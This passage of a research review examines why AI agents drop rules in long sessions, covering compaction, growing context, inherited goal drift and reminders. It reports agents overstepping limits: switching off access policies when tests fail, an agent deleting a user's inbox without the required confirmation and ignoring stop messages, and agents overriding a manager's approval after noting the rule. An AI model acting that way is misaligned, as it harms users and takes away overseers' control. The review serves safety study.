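Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents abandon rules more readily when the rules conflict with values they hold strongly. Habit could explain some of these results, because programmers normally keep passwords out of source code, and a model that follows normal practice will look as if it values security. The comments may also have been more persuasive in one direction than the other. A notice about privacy law is a better reason to abandon a rule than a complaint about accuracy, and many developers would want an agent to take such a notice seriously.

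### Whether agents treat security as an obstacle

Two of the three models broke a rule in order to write safer code, which counts against the general claim that agents see security only as an obstacle to the task. But the safer choice took little extra work, usually changing one setting or adding a line. The experiment therefore shows what these models prefer when both options are about equally easy.

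A preference of that kind may be too weak when the safe option is much harder. In the weighted-choice example, if the agent's own preference for security lowers the score of the one-line switch by 0.20 and the written rule lowers it by another 0.50, the switch scores 0.23. The proper repair scores 0.60, so the agent chooses it. But after failed attempts, the repair scores 0.20, so the agent switches the policy off despite the rule and its own preference.

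A model may therefore favour security when someone describes the conflict to it, but drop security when the conflict comes from a failing test. This is an inference, because none of these studies tested the same agent on the same conflict in both forms. A team could test it on the invoicing app by telling the agent in a comment that the access policy is slowing development. In other runs, the team would leave out the comment and give the agent an empty page and a failing test. If the agent kept the policy on in the first case and switched it off in the second, its response to the comment would be a poor guide to how it behaves when tests fail.

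### When a summary drops the rule

In a long session, the rule may no longer be in the agent's prompt. The prompt can hold only a limited amount of text, so many scaffolds replace older parts of the session with a short summary, a step called compaction. The summary usually records the state of the task but may leave out a standing rule.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, measured how often agents break a rule after their history is compacted. In each of nine simulated tasks, an agent received a rule, did some ordinary work and then got a request that would break the rule, such as sending an email outside the company. With the full history, none of the seven models broke a rule. After the history was compacted once, they broke the rule in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received it. The rates after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and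 Kimi K2.5.

A further test with GLM-5.1 separated the effect of losing the rule from the effect of a long session. The model broke no rules when it had a long, uncompressed history. It broke the rule in 60% of runs when it had a summary that omitted the rule, and in 0% when the rule was restored to the summary. The rate also depended on which model wrote the summary. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

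Agents seem to keep following some rules because of their training, even after the summary drops them. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms. It did not affect whether agents disabled audit logging, which is fairly similar to disabling an access policy. But agents in that test were openly asked to take the harmful action. An agent trying to fix an empty page may not see disabling an access policy as harmful.

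Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, and longer ones preserved more rules. When the limit rose from 15 words to 300, violations fell from 28% to 7%. The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule was. It raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules in a user's message but had no effect on rules in the system message. Rules in an instruction file aren't lost if the scaffold reloads the file after compaction, but this doesn't restore a rule that a developer typed during the session, because that rule isn't in the file.

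In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent used by Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, appears to have lost an instruction in this way. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent, which ran on her own computer, deleted her inbox although she had told it to ask for confirmation first. The same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox. In a post that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, Yue explained that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction to wait for her approval.

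This was an email task, not a coding task, and the explanation rests on Yue's own account. The extent of the damage is also uncertain, since the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails. Compaction doesn't fully explain the agent's behavior, because it carried on after Yue sent several new messages telling it to stop. Still, the case shows how a successful trial on a small inbox or repository can miss a failure that appears only when the session grows.

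### More text and more rules

A rule can also lose influence while it is still in the prompt, because the amount of other text the model works from keeps growing. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested this in a scripted debugging session. The agent read eight formatting rules at the start, three that required certain text and five that prohibited things such as bullet points. It then had to write a detailed incident report at some point between turns 5 and 25.

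Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25, but it included a required incident number every time. Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less often as a session gets longer but keep following requirements, and warns that the same decline may happen with security prohibitions.

The detailed results only partly support this. Mistral's compliance with a ban on code blocks also fell, but it stayed at 87% or higher for the other three prohibitions. Qwen 3.5 followed most of the prohibitions reliably but often omitted a required closing tag. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only two of 363 trials, and GPT-4.1 showed no steady trend. The rules were also stand-ins for security rules, and bullet points suit an incident report. Models may keep following a rule against exposing customer data much more reliably.

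Coding agents also become less compliant over a session on some tasks. McMillan ran Claude Code sessions in which the agent had to add a short comment to every function it wrote. The odds of compliance fell by 5.6% on average with each additional function. If the decline were steady, an agent that complied 80% of the time on its first function would comply about 63% of the time on its sixteenth.

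The decline was uneven, though. It was steepest when the agent built an analytics page, and there was no overall decline when it added a sign-in system. In sessions with a lapse, the median first lapse came at the fourth function, and the agent still complied 55% of the time after its first lapse. McMillan noticed the pattern during the analysis and had not planned to test it. Each session consisted of a single request, so the results may not apply to a conversation that lasts for hours.

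McMillan found no detectable effect of file length on compliance, which was 60.0% with a 25-line file and 64.0% with a 500-line one. The number of rules may matter more. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested five models on writing short essays under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules, and the share of essays that obeyed every rule fell as the number of rules increased.

That measure would fall as rules were added even if the model followed each one as reliably as before. A model with an independent 99% chance of following each rule would follow all of 10 rules 90% of the time, but all of 160 rules only 20% of the time. The result gives good reason to expect some violation when a file contains many rules, but it doesn't show that adding 150 style rules makes an agent more likely to disable an access policy. Instruction files tend to grow, so developers may end up with that many rules without intending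 to.

Coding agents may keep following rules in a repository's policy files for longer than rules in the user's messages. *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), which tests coding agents over several turns, found that compliance declined much less for the rules in policy files.

### Early exceptions that become a pattern

Language models tend to continue patterns in the preceding text, so one violation can make the next more likely. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated stock-trading task. The agent had instructions to maximise profit, but during the session it received messages pressing it to reduce emissions instead. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal over 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

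In a further test, the other models took over a session in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted from the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. Evidently, a model that resists argument can still copy a violation from the session's history.

An agent may also stick to an established pattern after it receives a new instruction. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old one. The version of Sonnet that reasoned before acting usually switched. The agent in the invoicing app could likewise keep switching the policy off if a developer lets it do so for one test table and then adds a rule against it.

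GPT-5 mini resisted drift for 30 steps in a trading experiment but gave up the efficiency rule by the ninth request in a coding experiment. The experiments used different tasks, rules and messages, and the number of steps can't explain the contrast. A model's behavior in one kind of long session is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

### Violations that don't come from forgetting

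In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that arrange care for patients, many violations came early, which suggests that rules don't simply lose their effect as a session goes on. Among runs that achieved the intended result, the first breach of a permission rule came at a median of 42% of the way through, and in 35% of them it came in the first third. Runs with a breach were also longer than valid ones, at 80 steps compared with 56, so breaking the rules didn't save the agents work.

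*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) provides stronger evidence that agents break rules they remember. It gave 12 open models office tasks that they could finish only by overriding someone else's authority, such as a manager's approval. The rule against this was in an internal document, and the scaffold prompted the agent to continue whenever it stopped early. Almost all violations came after the agent had seen the rule. In most of the runs checked for this, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it.

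The instruction to keep working increased violations. An agent can therefore become more likely to break a rule during a long session, even if it still has the rule in memory, because each time it tries to stop, it receives another request to finish.

### Whether reminders help

Reminders work best when the rule has disappeared from the agent's context. When Chen had the scaffold restore the rule's exact wording after each compaction, violations fell to 0% in all seven models. The reminder took about 47 tokens, and in a separate check, agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions.

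The evidence on reminding an agent of a rule that is still in its prompt is weaker. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) found that instructions lost influence in long sessions, so the scaffold it describes repeats relevant ones as the agent works. In early experiments, the agent complied noticeably more when reminders appeared in user messages than in system messages. Outside coding, *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) found that explicit safety warnings made most models act more safely, though the benefit varied by model and type of risk.

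A reminder may work for reasons other than its content. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 57 long sessions, most of them coding work, and measured whether models kept their usual assistant manner. The manner often changed early but did not keep changing as the session grew. One short exchange restating the expected manner restored it in nearly all the models tested, but comparisons with placebo exchanges suggested that a more general reset was responsible. Keeping a manner is different from following a rule, but the result is a good reason to keep the unrelated-rule group in the restatement test for the invoicing app.

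An agent can also notice a rule and still break it. McMillan's agent followed the comment rule for 72.0% of functions in sessions where it explicitly mentioned the rule, and for 62.8% in the others.

None of these studies tested restating a security prohibition just before a coding agent takes a risky step. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions every seven to ten turns, depending on the model, but none of the experiment's three conditions included a reminder. McMillan suggests having the scaffold restate the rule during the session but did not test this either. Saebo and colleagues' experiment provides indirect evidence that text close to the action can strongly influence an agent, since comments beside the code it was editing sometimes outweighed a rule in the system prompt. But those comments gave the agent new reasons to act differently, which a reminder would not do.

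*OPRD* (2026) describes a way to time reminders precisely. The scaffold checks the latest tool result and the agent's proposed action. If they match a known situation, it discards the action, adds a reminder and prompts the agent to choose again. In the invoicing app, a scaffold that can recognise a command to change the access policy can also block it. The reminder would therefore be more useful one step earlier, when the query has returned no results and the agent could still expose the invoices in a way that no filter would catch.
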